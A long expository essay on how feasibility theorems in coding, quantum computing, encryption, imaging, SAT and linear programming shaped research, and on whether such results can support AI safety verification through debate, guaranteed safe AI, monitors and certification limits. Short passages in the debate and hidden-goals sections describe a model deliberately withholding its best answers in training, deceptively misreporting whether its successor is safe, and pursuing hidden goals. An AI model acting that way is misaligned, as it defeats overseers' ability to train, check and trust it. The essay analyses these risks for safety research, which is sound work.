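In 2025 a Harvard-led group reported a similar reduction in errors using neutral atoms instead of superconducting circuits. QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines, acknowledges that no system has yet run fault-tolerantly for long enough and at a large enough scale for practical government work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme that aims for a useful machine by 2033, almost 40 years after the theorem.

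The roadmap and the call for proposals are unusually direct evidence, since the roadmap names the theorem as the basis of its goals and the call ties grants to those goals. They show more clearly that the theorem shaped how the money was spent than that it brought the money in. The panel consisted of researchers in the field, and ARDA's roadmap carries a disclaimer that it is not the government's official position. The roadmap also notes the importance of factoring for encryption, which gave intelligence agencies a reason to pay for the research regardless of the theorem. The threshold theorem removed a strong objection to that research and gave the funders something to measure.

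### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption normally protects data only while it is stored or in transit, because a company has to decrypt the data to process it. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked whether a computer could work on encrypted data directly and produce an encrypted answer. For the next 30 years, the known schemes could handle only some operations, such as additions without multiplications.

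In 2009 Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, constructed the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any computation. A simpler version that he published with van Dijk and others in 2010 needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p, say 1,001 (real keys are far longer). To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a random number q and a small random number r, and compute

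c = pq + 2r + m

The key holder decrypts c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 7,014. With q = 5 and r = 4, the bit 0 becomes 5,013. Their sum leaves a remainder of 15, which is odd, matching 1 + 0 = 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 56, which is even, matching 1 × 0 = 0. Someone without the key can therefore add and multiply the hidden bits, which is enough to build any computation.

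The remainder, or noise, grows and can make decryption fail. Multiplying the product by itself makes the noise 56², or 3,136, which is larger than the key. The actual remainder is then 133, which is odd, so decryption gives 1 instead of the correct answer, 0.

Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. The computer that does the work also receives an encrypted copy of the secret key. When an encrypted bit becomes too noisy, the computer runs the decryption procedure on it as an encrypted computation. The result is the same bit, still encrypted, with only the noise that the procedure adds. Gentry proved that if a scheme can run its own decryption procedure and one further operation before the noise gets too large, it can perform any number of operations. He then constructed a scheme that meets this condition. Its security depends on the unproved assumptions that certain problems about high-dimensional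 grids of points are hard and that publishing an encrypted copy of the key is safe.

DARPA responded within about a year, asking in July 2010 for proposals for a programme called PROCEED ("Programming Computation on Encrypted Data"). The text of the call, which a cryptography blog reproduced in *New DARPA Programs in Cryptography* (2010), cites Gentry's 2009 work in the first of its six research areas. *DARPA BAA on homomorphic encryption*, a message that Metzger (2010) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, described the goal as practical versions of an idea "only recently" shown to be possible in theory.

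Other US programmes followed. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, committed $1 million to making homomorphic encryption easier for programmers to use (Machi, *IARPA program seeks more efficient data security*). In 2020 DARPA announced a larger programme, DPRIVE, to build specialised chips for homomorphic encryption. DARPA (2020) explained that bootstrapping still took an enormous amount of computation, and programme manager Tom Rondeau called running the method in software on standard processors "a nearly impossible challenge".

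The DPRIVE programme aims to run encrypted computations within a factor of ten of the time unencrypted ones take, according to *DPRIVE* (2023), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Four teams won contracts: Galois, Duality Technologies, SRI International, and Intel, which worked with Microsoft (Defense One, 2021). SRI's contract was worth $11.5 million (SRI International, 2021), and Duality's was worth $14.5 million, according to myMotherLode's *Duality scores $14M DARPA contract for hardware-accelerated homomorphic encryption*.

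Gentry and Halevi's 2011 implementation took up to half an hour to refresh a single encrypted bit at its highest security setting. By 2024, Apple was using homomorphic encryption on iPhones to look up information about callers without revealing their numbers to the server. Such a lookup needs only a short calculation, so it can avoid the refreshing step, called bootstrapping. Limited uses thus took about 15 years to arrive, and long computations are still much slower on encrypted data than on unencrypted data.

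Of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence of cause and effect. The call appeared soon after the theorem and cited it. Later, Defense One reported Rondeau's account that PROCEED began after Gentry's work, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, described the programme as building on Gentry's discovery.

But even PROCEED did not depend entirely on Gentry's theorem. Another of its six areas was secure multiparty computation, an approach from the 1980s in which several computers work together on data that none of them can read. DARPA's *Programming Computation on Encrypted Data* calls homomorphic encryption "one strategy" and gives the security risks of cloud computing as the reason for the programme. In DARPA (2021), Rondeau justified DPRIVE by pointing to the threat from quantum computers and the misuse of personal data. Without Gentry's theorem, DARPA might still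 have paid for some work on encrypted computing, but probably not for work on homomorphic encryption.

### Compressed sensing and MRI

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes measurements one after another, and each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixels in the image. By ordinary algebra, finding a million unknown pixel values takes a million independent measurements. Patients therefore had to lie still for a long time, which is especially hard for children. But engineers knew that images compress well, because most of the numbers in a suitable description of an image are close to zero.

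Suppose an unknown list x of n numbers has at most k non-zero entries. We take m measurements, y = Ax, where A is a known matrix and m is much smaller than n. Many lists fit the measurements, and we want the one with the fewest non-zero entries. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding this list is NP-hard in general. If 1,000 of a million numbers are non-zero, there are about 10³⁴³² possible sets of positions for them to try.

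Candès, Romberg and Tao, and independently Donoho, found a way round this in work from 2004 to 2006. Instead of counting the non-zero entries, they minimised the sum of the absolute values:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to Ax = y

This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. To see why it favours sparse answers, take three unknown numbers and measure only x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. Suppose both measurements equal 5. The possible answers are (5 − s, 5 − s, s) for any s, and the sum of absolute values is

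2|5 − s| + |s|

This is smallest at s = 5, which gives the sparse answer (0, 0, 5). If the measurements are 5 and 0, the same method gives (5, 0, 0). With these two measurements, the method recovers every list of three numbers in which only one is not zero.

The general theorem needs a condition on A. It must approximately preserve the length of every list z with at most 2k non-zero entries:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

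The condition concerns 2k entries because the difference between two lists with k non-zero entries can have up to 2k. If A preserves the length of that difference, the two lists cannot give the same measurements. Candès showed in 2008 that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the linear program recovers every list with k non-zero entries exactly. A random matrix satisfies the condition with high probability once the number of measurements is at least a constant times

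k log(n/k)

For the list of a million numbers with 1,000 non-zero entries, k log(n/k) is about 6,900. The method needs a modest constant times that many measurements, which is tens of thousands instead of a million.

Researchers studying feasibility for neural networks hope for results of this kind, where the general problem is still NP-hard but a fast and exact method exists for a class of problems that matters in practice.

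Medical imaging was one of the original examples. Candès, Romberg and Tao reconstructed a standard test image exactly from 22 lines of measurements, about 4 per cent of the full set. In 2007 Lustig, Donoho and Pauly adapted the method to real MRI scans, and radiologists at Stanford's children's hospital soon tried it on patients. In 2017, a little over ten years after the theorem, US regulators cleared commercial scanner software based on compressed sensing. Adoption was easier because scanners already collected suitable measurements, so most of the changes were in software.

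Public money also went into other uses. DARPA's Analog-to-Information programme, for example, supported radio receivers that take fewer samples than the traditional theory requires. The programme's existence shows interest in the idea, but not how much of the money depended on the theorem.

The best-known account of how the theorem came to be used in hospitals is Donoho's own. He presented it as a success for federally funded mathematics at a 2017 briefing for the US Congress, and published it in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2018. He knows the history well because he took part in both the theorem and the MRI work, but the briefing was meant to show the value of such funding. The joint 2007 paper is better evidence because it shows one of the discoverers applying the idea to MRI within a few years.

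The method was older than the theorems. Geophysicists had minimised sums of absolute values since the 1970s to find sharp layers in seismic data, and MRI researchers had long tried to reconstruct images from incomplete scans. The theorems showed when such methods work and how many measurements they need. Real scans do not quite satisfy the conditions, because a scanner measures along smooth paths and cannot choose its measurements completely at random, so radiologists still had to test the method on patients.

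### What the theorems had in common

None of the four theorems fully combines a numerical target, an assumption that engineers could check, and a proof that showed them what to build, so this combination can't be the whole explanation for their influence.

| Theorem | Numerical target | Checkable assumption | Constructive proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's coding theorem | capacity, or minimum energy per bit | yes, by measuring the noise | no practical decoder |
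| Quantum threshold theorem | error rate below the threshold | mostly, though independence of errors is harder to check | yes, but with many extra qubits |
| Homomorphic encryption | none in the theorem | no, the hardness assumptions are unproved | yes, but extremely slow |
| Compressed sensing | about k log(n/k) measurements | partly, since checking a given matrix is NP-hard | yes, a linear program |

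The numerical target has the best support in the funders' documents. NASA's engineers compared their code with Shannon's limit and aimed for half the remaining gain. ARDA's panel compared experimental error rates with the threshold. DARPA chose an acceptable speed itself, because Gentry's theorem did not include one. In each case, a programme manager could tell how much progress the researchers had made and how much remained.

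Shannon's limit was a trustworthy target for deep-space communication because its assumption of Gaussian noise could be checked. Massey writes that nobody had ever observed a deviation from that model in deep space. But DARPA funded homomorphic encryption even though its security assumptions were unproved, as they are for most modern cryptography. Cryptographers accept years of failed attempts to break a scheme as a substitute for proof.

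Funding may come sooner when a feasibility proof is constructive, though four cases are too few to be sure. DARPA called for proposals about a year after Gentry published a scheme that worked, though slowly. NASA began planning for coding more than a decade after Shannon's nonconstructive proof, but it was founded only in 1958 and could not have started much sooner.

All four theorems also addressed problems that someone already had reason to pay to solve. NASA wanted more data from distant spacecraft, intelligence agencies cared about codebreaking, government departments were moving data to the cloud, and hospitals wanted faster scans. A theorem about a task nobody needed would probably have had much less influence, even with a clear target and a constructive proof. These four cases are successes picked with hindsight, so they cannot show how often a feasibility theorem attracts support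 or sends researchers in the wrong direction.

Among the results on neural networks, ARC's matching sampling principle comes closest to a target like Shannon's, because it requires estimates to be at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues supplied both a proof and an algorithm for wide random networks. For trained networks, there is not yet a proof or an algorithm, or a precise assumption about their structure that an engineer could check.

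## Where did theorems about feasibility mislead or matter little?

The four theorems in the previous section are successes, but feasibility theorems in other fields have sometimes misled researchers or mattered little in practice. *Perceptrons* (1969) gave correct proofs about simple neural networks, but it helped persuade many researchers that all neural networks were not worth pursuing. Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers now solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables. In linear programming, the simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, but it easily outperformed the ellipsoid method, the first with a polynomial guarantee.

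### What *Perceptrons* proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network machine, in the late 1950s. In one version, 400 inputs arranged in a square fed 512 "association units", each of which read at most 40 inputs. Adjustable weights connected these units to eight outputs, and an output switched on if its weighted total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the adjustable weights performs a task, his training rule finds one after finitely many corrections. His theorem does not determine which tasks have such a setting.

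Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT took up that question in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of inputs that any association unit reads. In their view, a perceptron was interesting only if its order stayed small as the image grew, because perceptrons were meant to combine many simple local observations. They proved that computing parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd, needs an order equal to the number of inputs, so at least one unit has to read the whole image.

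To see why, suppose a perceptron of order k computes the parity of n inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are active, so we can average the perceptron over every way of shuffling the inputs and it will still work. Its total now depends only on the number m of active inputs, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The total must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it switches sides n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so k is at least n.

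With two inputs, parity is the "exclusive-or" function, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. If an output unit reads the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it needs

t ≥ 0, w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

which is impossible. A hidden layer removes the difficulty. The running example computes |x|, so if we give it x₁ − x₂ as its input, it computes exclusive-or:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

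A hidden layer of n threshold units can compute the parity of n inputs if each unit is connected to every input. Unit j switches on when at least j inputs are active, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. So the parity theorem limits hidden layers only when each unit is connected to just part of the image.

Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. In their argument, each association unit sees only a small disc, and the figure is so long that no unit sees both ends. Such a figure can be drawn in two pieces so that altering either end alone connects it, but altering both leaves it in two pieces. If the perceptron classifies the figure correctly before and after each single alteration, each alteration raises the total above the threshold. Making both raises it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

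### What readers took it to prove

The book has no comparable theorem about training networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. But Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that many people took the book to show that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. Papert said much the same in 1988, and blamed the field's tendency to make universal judgements. He and Minsky had themselves encouraged this reading in a 1971 report for funding agencies. They wrote that almost nothing was known about one kind of machine with a hidden layer, but that they believed it could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

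Historians disagree about whether the book cost neural network researchers their funding. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

The dates are evidence against this. A 1961 review had already used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and explained that more layers would help but nobody knew how to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to find a training rule, failed, and by the mid-1960s was moving to adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966. Marvin Denicoff worked at the Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main funder. He told Olazaran that well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000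 or $50,000. The defence research agency ARPA could offer millions, but it preferred symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and symbols.

According to the "official history" of the perceptrons controversy, Minsky and Papert showed that progress was impossible and the field had to abandon neural networks. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this story arose because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed legitimacy, and that people rewrote it when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert was also sceptical of the official history, and in *One AI or Many?* he describes it as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" in which he has an assigned role.

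The book probably did not cause the first loss of funding, but it may have made recovery harder. Its publication date doesn't settle the question, because Olazaran also found that many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and much of his evidence about funding comes from interviews some 20 years later. The main technical obstacle was the lack of a method for training networks with several layers. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error, removed that obstacle in the 1980s. The parity theorem is still true, but it has little bearing on the networks people now train.

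Sälzer and Lange's doubt that useful classes of network have a polynomial-time check may be right, but it is also a judgement that goes beyond what they proved.

### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability, or SAT, generalizes 3-SAT by allowing clauses of any length. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. Yet Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that solvers now routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from chip design, software analysis and planning.

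Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out which other values this forces, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the cause. For example, suppose a formula contains the clauses

- not A, or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

and the solver has guessed 50 other variables before it tries setting A to true. The first two clauses force B and C to be true, which violates the third. A solver that merely backtracked might rediscover this for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of the earlier guesses. A CDCL solver learns the clause "not A" and never makes the mistake again.

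Cook's theorem concerns only the worst case and does not identify which formulas will be easy. Researchers have proposed many explanations for why some formulas are easy, and the table lists some of the main ones.

| Proposed explanation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The ratio of clauses to variables | It predicts the hardness of random formulas but not of industrial ones |
| Small treewidth, meaning that the formula's graph is nearly a tree | Many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are still easy |
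| A small backdoor, meaning a few variables whose values make the rest easy | Industrial formulas often have large backdoors |
| Community structure, meaning loosely connected clusters of variables | It correlates with speed, but formulas with good community structure can still be hard |

The evidence on treewidth comes from *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021). *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard even when the clusters are well separated.

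Singh and colleagues propose a new explanation, the proofdoor. They divide an unsatisfiable formula into k chunks that a solver can work through in order, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has deduced so far. Suppose each summary has at most c clauses, and each of those depends on at most s clauses of the previous summary. Suppose also that each chunk has pathwidth at most w, where pathwidth measures how far the chunk's graph is from a simple chain. For a formula with n variables, there is then a proof of unsatisfiability whose length is at most a constant times

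n · 3^(w+s) · k · c

This is polynomial if w and s grow only like log n while c and k grow like n. Formulas for checking that x + y equals y + x in floating-point hardware provably meet these conditions. But the theorem guarantees a fast solution only if the solver makes the right choices, and deciding whether a formula has a good proofdoor is NP-hard.

There is some evidence that proofdoors matter for real solvers. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) found that scrambling formulas enlarged their proofdoors and slowed the solver. It describes the proofdoor as the first measure that both comes with a polynomial bound on proof length and tracks how solvers behave on industrial formulas. If this holds up, it will explain the solvers' success decades after they achieved it. The explanation does not automatically carry over to neural networks. Circuit formulas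 may divide so well because engineers assemble circuits from separate parts, and trained networks are not built that way.

Theorems about the proof method that solvers use have been more informative. CDCL solvers produce resolution proofs, in which each step combines two clauses, and some simple facts have only very long resolution proofs. One is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with one per hole. The formula for 50 holes has only 2,550 variables, but the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, and solvers do struggle with such formulas.

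### Model checking and the Pentium bug

Model checking determines whether a system with finitely many states, such as a chip, satisfies a property expressed in temporal logic. Branching-time logic can express properties such as "from every state the chip can reach, it can get back to the reset state". To check this property, an algorithm marks the reset state, then repeatedly marks every state that leads to a marked state in one step, until there are no new states to mark. The property holds if every reachable state is marked. Checking a formula takes time proportional to the size of the state graph multiplied by the length of the formula.

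This result, from the 1980s, bounds the running time by a polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so an algorithm that lists them one by one can't finish in any practical amount of time.

Symbolic model checking avoids listing states one by one by storing sets of them as decision diagrams, like the ones for binarised networks. The set "register 1 is on" contains half of the 10³⁰ states, but its diagram has a single decision box. The marking procedure works on entire sets at once, and by 1990 researchers had checked systems with more than 10²⁰ states. The worst case was no better than before, because some sets have enormous diagrams. Later tools often unrolled the circuit for a fixed number of steps and gave the resulting formula to a SAT solver, so they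 got better as solvers improved.

Chip makers also needed a reason to pay for this work, and Intel got one in 1994 from a bug that made its Pentium processor sometimes give wrong answers when dividing. The chip looked up part of each calculation in a table, and *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the bug to 16 missing entries, five of which could cause errors. Intel at first considered it an extremely minor technical problem. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

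*Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019) reports that after the Pentium recall, Intel's managers demanded that this never happen again, and in 1996 the company began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit. *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design* (O'Leary, 2009) reports that by 2009 Intel had used formal verification in production for a decade, on products including the Pentium 4 and Core i7. Intel's system combined theorem proving with symbolic trajectory evaluation, which simulates a circuit with symbols in place of particular bits, so that one run covers many inputs. On the Pentium 4, formal verification caught several subtle bugs that ordinary simulation had missed, any of which might have led to another recall.

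McLellan was writing on an industry blog 25 years after the bug, but the timing fits his account. The problem was just as complex in 1996 as in 1994, but Intel's idea of how much a missed error could cost had changed. Still, if researchers hadn't already developed symbolic techniques, the recall would have given Intel a reason to verify its designs but no method for doing so.

### Linear programming

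Exact verification of a ReLU network relies on linear programs, which computers solve quickly. For a long time nobody could explain why the most popular method, the simplex method George Dantzig introduced in 1947, was so fast. The inequalities of a linear program describe a shape with flat sides, and if an optimum exists, some corner is optimal. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the objective until no further improvement is possible.

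Some shapes allow very long routes. Suppose we want to maximise y subject to

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4

The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). The best corner, (0, 1), is one edge away from (0, 0), but a route that starts along the other edge visits all four corners, with y increasing at every step. The same construction in d dimensions has 2^d corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that a standard rule for choosing edges can lead the simplex method through every corner of such a shape, which takes about 10¹⁵ steps with 50 variables. On the problems people wanted to solve, the number of steps was usually only a small multiple of the number of constraints.

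In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the simplex method remained far faster in practice. The ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a slightly smaller ellipsoid. With 1,000 variables, each step reduces the volume by only about 0.05 per cent, so halving it takes about 1,400 steps. The basic method shrinks the ellipsoid at this rate on both easy and hard problems, so its typical speed is not much better than its worst case.

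Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, were both polynomial and fast. They travel through the inside of the shape, and a penalty keeps them away from the sides. To maximise x between 0 and 1, for instance, one can maximise

x + μ(ln x + ln(1 − x))

for smaller and smaller values of μ. The best x is 0.618 for μ = 1, 0.910 for μ = 0.1 and 0.990 for μ = 0.01, so it approaches the true answer, 1. Even here the guarantee is incomplete. Allamigeon, Dadush and colleagues, in *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex*, note that the proven running times depend on the number of digits in the data, or on measures of the problem's difficulty that can be arbitrarily large for a given number of variables.

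The best-known explanation for the speed of the simplex method arrived more than 50 years after the method itself. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proved that a little random noise in the data makes the expected running time polynomial, even if an adversary chose the original problem. For d variables, n constraints and noise of standard deviation σ, their bound was of order

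σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶

For 10 variables, 100 constraints and noise of σ = 0.01, the theorem's bound is 10²⁸⁷ steps. The feasible region has at most 1.7 × 10¹³ corners, so counting them gives a far better bound for a problem of this size. Later work steadily improved the bound. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives about 80,000 steps for the same problem, ignoring constant factors. But the noise turns the many exact zeros in real data into small non-zero numbers, so the noisy problems differ from the ones people solve.

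In November 2026 OpenAI settled two old questions about linear programming (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). One result is an algorithm that takes a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the data have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners of the feasible region. So no simplex method that moves only between exact corners runs in polynomial time on every problem.

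In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects this result to have little practical effect on the simplex method. According to an AI model she consulted, the smallest counterexample in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. More importantly, real programs do not keep to exact corners. They often shift the constraints or costs slightly on purpose, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that shifts the constraints runs in polynomial time. The software company MOSEK, which has been writing new simplex code since 2020, lists such shifts, known as perturbation, among the code's main ingredients.

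Soltanalian proved that exact verification of ReLU networks, by contrast, stays hard under small random changes to the weights.

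## Do these theorems cover the properties AI safety needs, and who funds the attempt?

The theorems mostly do not yet cover the properties AI safety needs. Verification requires a specification, and there is no agreed specification for honesty or for the absence of hidden goals. Public agencies in Britain and the United States are nevertheless funding research on mathematical guarantees for AI. Two British programmes have budgets of £27 million and £59 million, though much of that money goes to software tools and to fields other than complexity theory.

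### Which properties have a specification?

Engineers can already precisely state the first two properties in the table, but safety researchers would most like to verify the other four.

| Property | Formal specification | Inputs to cover | Theorems that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision-avoidance score stays below a limit | yes | a box of five measurements | exact verification |
| The answer to a checkable problem is right | yes, one for each kind of problem | every problem of that kind | proofs of single answers |
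| Catastrophic actions are very rare | only relative to a detector | typical inputs from a stated distribution | sampling, estimates from weights |
| No input leads to a catastrophic action | only relative to a detector | every possible input | exact or one-sided verification |
| The model is honest | candidates only | all questions, including ones people cannot judge | theorems about debate |
| The model has no hidden goals | none agreed | situations that never arose in training | backdoor defences, in part |

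"Catastrophic" describes events in the world, but a verifier works with a network's outputs. A program that detects catastrophes, like the one in ARC's example, can replace the word in a specification, which then requires that the detector never flag the model's output. A verifier could treat the model and the detector as one large network. But this specification permits any catastrophe that the detector misses. A proof for every input would also have to cover every possible prompt.

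Hidden goals are harder to specify. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agents learned to reach the end instead of the coin. To catch this failure, it is enough to specify that the agent must reach the coin wherever the coin is, without defining "goal". With a language model, the hard part is thinking of the equivalent of "wherever the coin is" before anyone has seen the failure.

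Agarwal argues that alignment as a whole will never have a formal target, because human values and intentions can't be fully formalised. If so, calling a system "99% aligned" is meaningless, because there is nothing to measure the percentage against. This is a good argument against certifying alignment in general, but a weaker one against certifying narrower properties, which don't require formalising all human values.

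### Honesty and debate

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose honesty as the first target of its alignment research in 2025, partly because honesty, though still hard to define precisely, is easier to define than other aspects of alignment. An honest model can be mistaken, so honesty is a weaker requirement than correctness. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, offers an "initial guess" that a model is honest if no small circuit of a certain kind can distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. The idea seems to be that if a simple check could pick out the mistakes, the model had the information to avoid them.

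The theorem closest to what AI safety needs is about correctness. Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018, in which models argue against each other and a human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid this. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that in equilibrium, when neither model can gain by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

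The theorem has demanding conditions. The estimator needs more computation than the prover by a certain factor, and the question needs several independent pieces of evidence so that no single mistake decides the answer. The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm, which UK AISI suspects is unavoidable without further assumptions.

A safety argument based on debate also needs more than this theorem. UK AISI lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

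- Training has taught the models to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The models behave similarly after deployment.
- Being correct most of the time is good enough.

The theorem supports the second claim. The first could fail if a model deliberately withheld its best answers, so that training never reinforced them.

The fourth is a problem for any guarantee that holds for a fraction 1 − ε of answers. If ε is one in a million and a model gives a million answers a day, it makes about one error a day. Random errors would usually be on something trivial, but a deceptive model might give its one wrong answer when someone asks whether its successor is safe to deploy. UK AISI identifies this as the worst case for safety. Random testing has the same weakness when an adversary picks the inputs, but here the adversary is the model.

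### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

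In a simple example, a water tank must always hold between 10 and 90 litres. Each minute, a controller adds 5 litres if the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise. In the world model, between 2 and 3 litres drain away each minute. The tank therefore gains 2 to 3 litres from a level below 50 and loses 2 to 3 from 50 or above. If it starts in the safe range, it is still there a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that, so it stays there for ever. This proof is short, even though reachability for systems that run in a loop is undecidable in general.

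The main attraction of this approach is that the proof covers situations nobody thought to test, and anyone can check it. Even if a model with a trillion parameters wrote the tank's rule, the verifier only has to examine the rule and doesn't need to understand the model. This is the best reply to the objection that large networks are impossible to verify, though it works only when the AI's product is much simpler than the AI. UK AISI thinks full formal verification of AI systems themselves "may be too hard to realistically achieve".

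Another objection is that world models are inaccurate. If a pipe cracks and 6 litres drain away each minute, the tank loses at least a litre a minute and eventually leaves the safe range. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the tank. Probabilistic proofs have the same problem. If a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million, but the model's estimate of that chance may be off by one in a thousand, the real limit is only about one in a thousand.

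One reply is to use conservative models, for example ones that allow a range of drainage rates instead of a single rate. Another is to monitor the system while it runs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers all three together. In the tank example, the monitor would detect the leak within a minute and could hand control to the backup. But someone must have foreseen leaks well enough to design a backup that can handle them.

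The third objection is that the properties that matter most have no specification. Experts can write a good specification for a tank or a power grid. But verifying an assistant that advises millions of people would require a world model that predicts how each conversation affects the person, and nobody knows how to build such a model. The case for guaranteed safety is therefore much stronger for software and control systems than for general assistants.

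### Is certifying alignment impossible?

In March 2026 Agarwal presented an impossibility theorem for alignment certificates. It concerns a verifier with three properties. The verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system. It is general if it certifies every aligned system and its certificates cover every possible input. It is tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that any two of these rule out the third:

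1. A sound and general verifier has to solve exact verification. This is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and undecidable for transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited intermediate reasoning. So the verifier is not tractable.
2. Swapping two neurons, along with their weights, changes a network's internals but not its outputs. A sound verifier must give both versions the same verdict, but alignment may depend on the internals. So a sound and tractable verifier is not general.
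3. A polynomial-time verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and two networks may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. So a general and tractable verifier is not sound.

The three barriers that Agarwal describes as independent all lead to logically the same conclusion, that no verifier has all three properties. The first argument already establishes this, assuming P ≠ NP, so the other two matter only if they work without that assumption.

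The second argument doesn't work. Swapping the neurons of the running example gives ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is still |x|. Two networks that agree on every input behave identically even in situations that never came up in training. The CoinRun agents, which Agarwal offers as evidence, matched well-behaved agents only on the training levels. The theorem also assumes both that alignment depends only on the function a network computes and that two networks computing the same function can differ in alignment. These assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated applies to no case.

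The third argument holds only for a verifier that can run the network but can't read its weights. In the running example, solving two linear programs proved that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for infinitely many inputs. Changing a network's behaviour on untested inputs means changing its weights, and a verifier that reads them might detect the change.

The remaining argument, from NP-hardness and undecidability, applies to a procedure that must be right about every system. It doesn't directly imply anything about a single network, because for any one network and specification, a one-line program prints the correct answer, although we may not know which program it is. A developer needs to know whether their particular network has a proof short enough to find.

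Undecidability also doesn't rule out verifying particular systems. Rice's theorem, which Agarwal uses, states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute, but engineers have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. A model with finite precision and a fixed maximum prompt length has finitely many inputs, so whether it has a given property is decidable in principle, though there are far too many inputs to try them all.

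A developer can also do without completeness. If the verifier can't certify a safe model, the developer can train another, just as certified training looks for weights that a fast check can verify. Agarwal accepts that useful guarantees are possible once any of the three requirements is relaxed, and recommends combining partial guarantees. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal certificate, but it isn't a reason to expect verification to fail on a specific model.

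### Are trained networks a special case?

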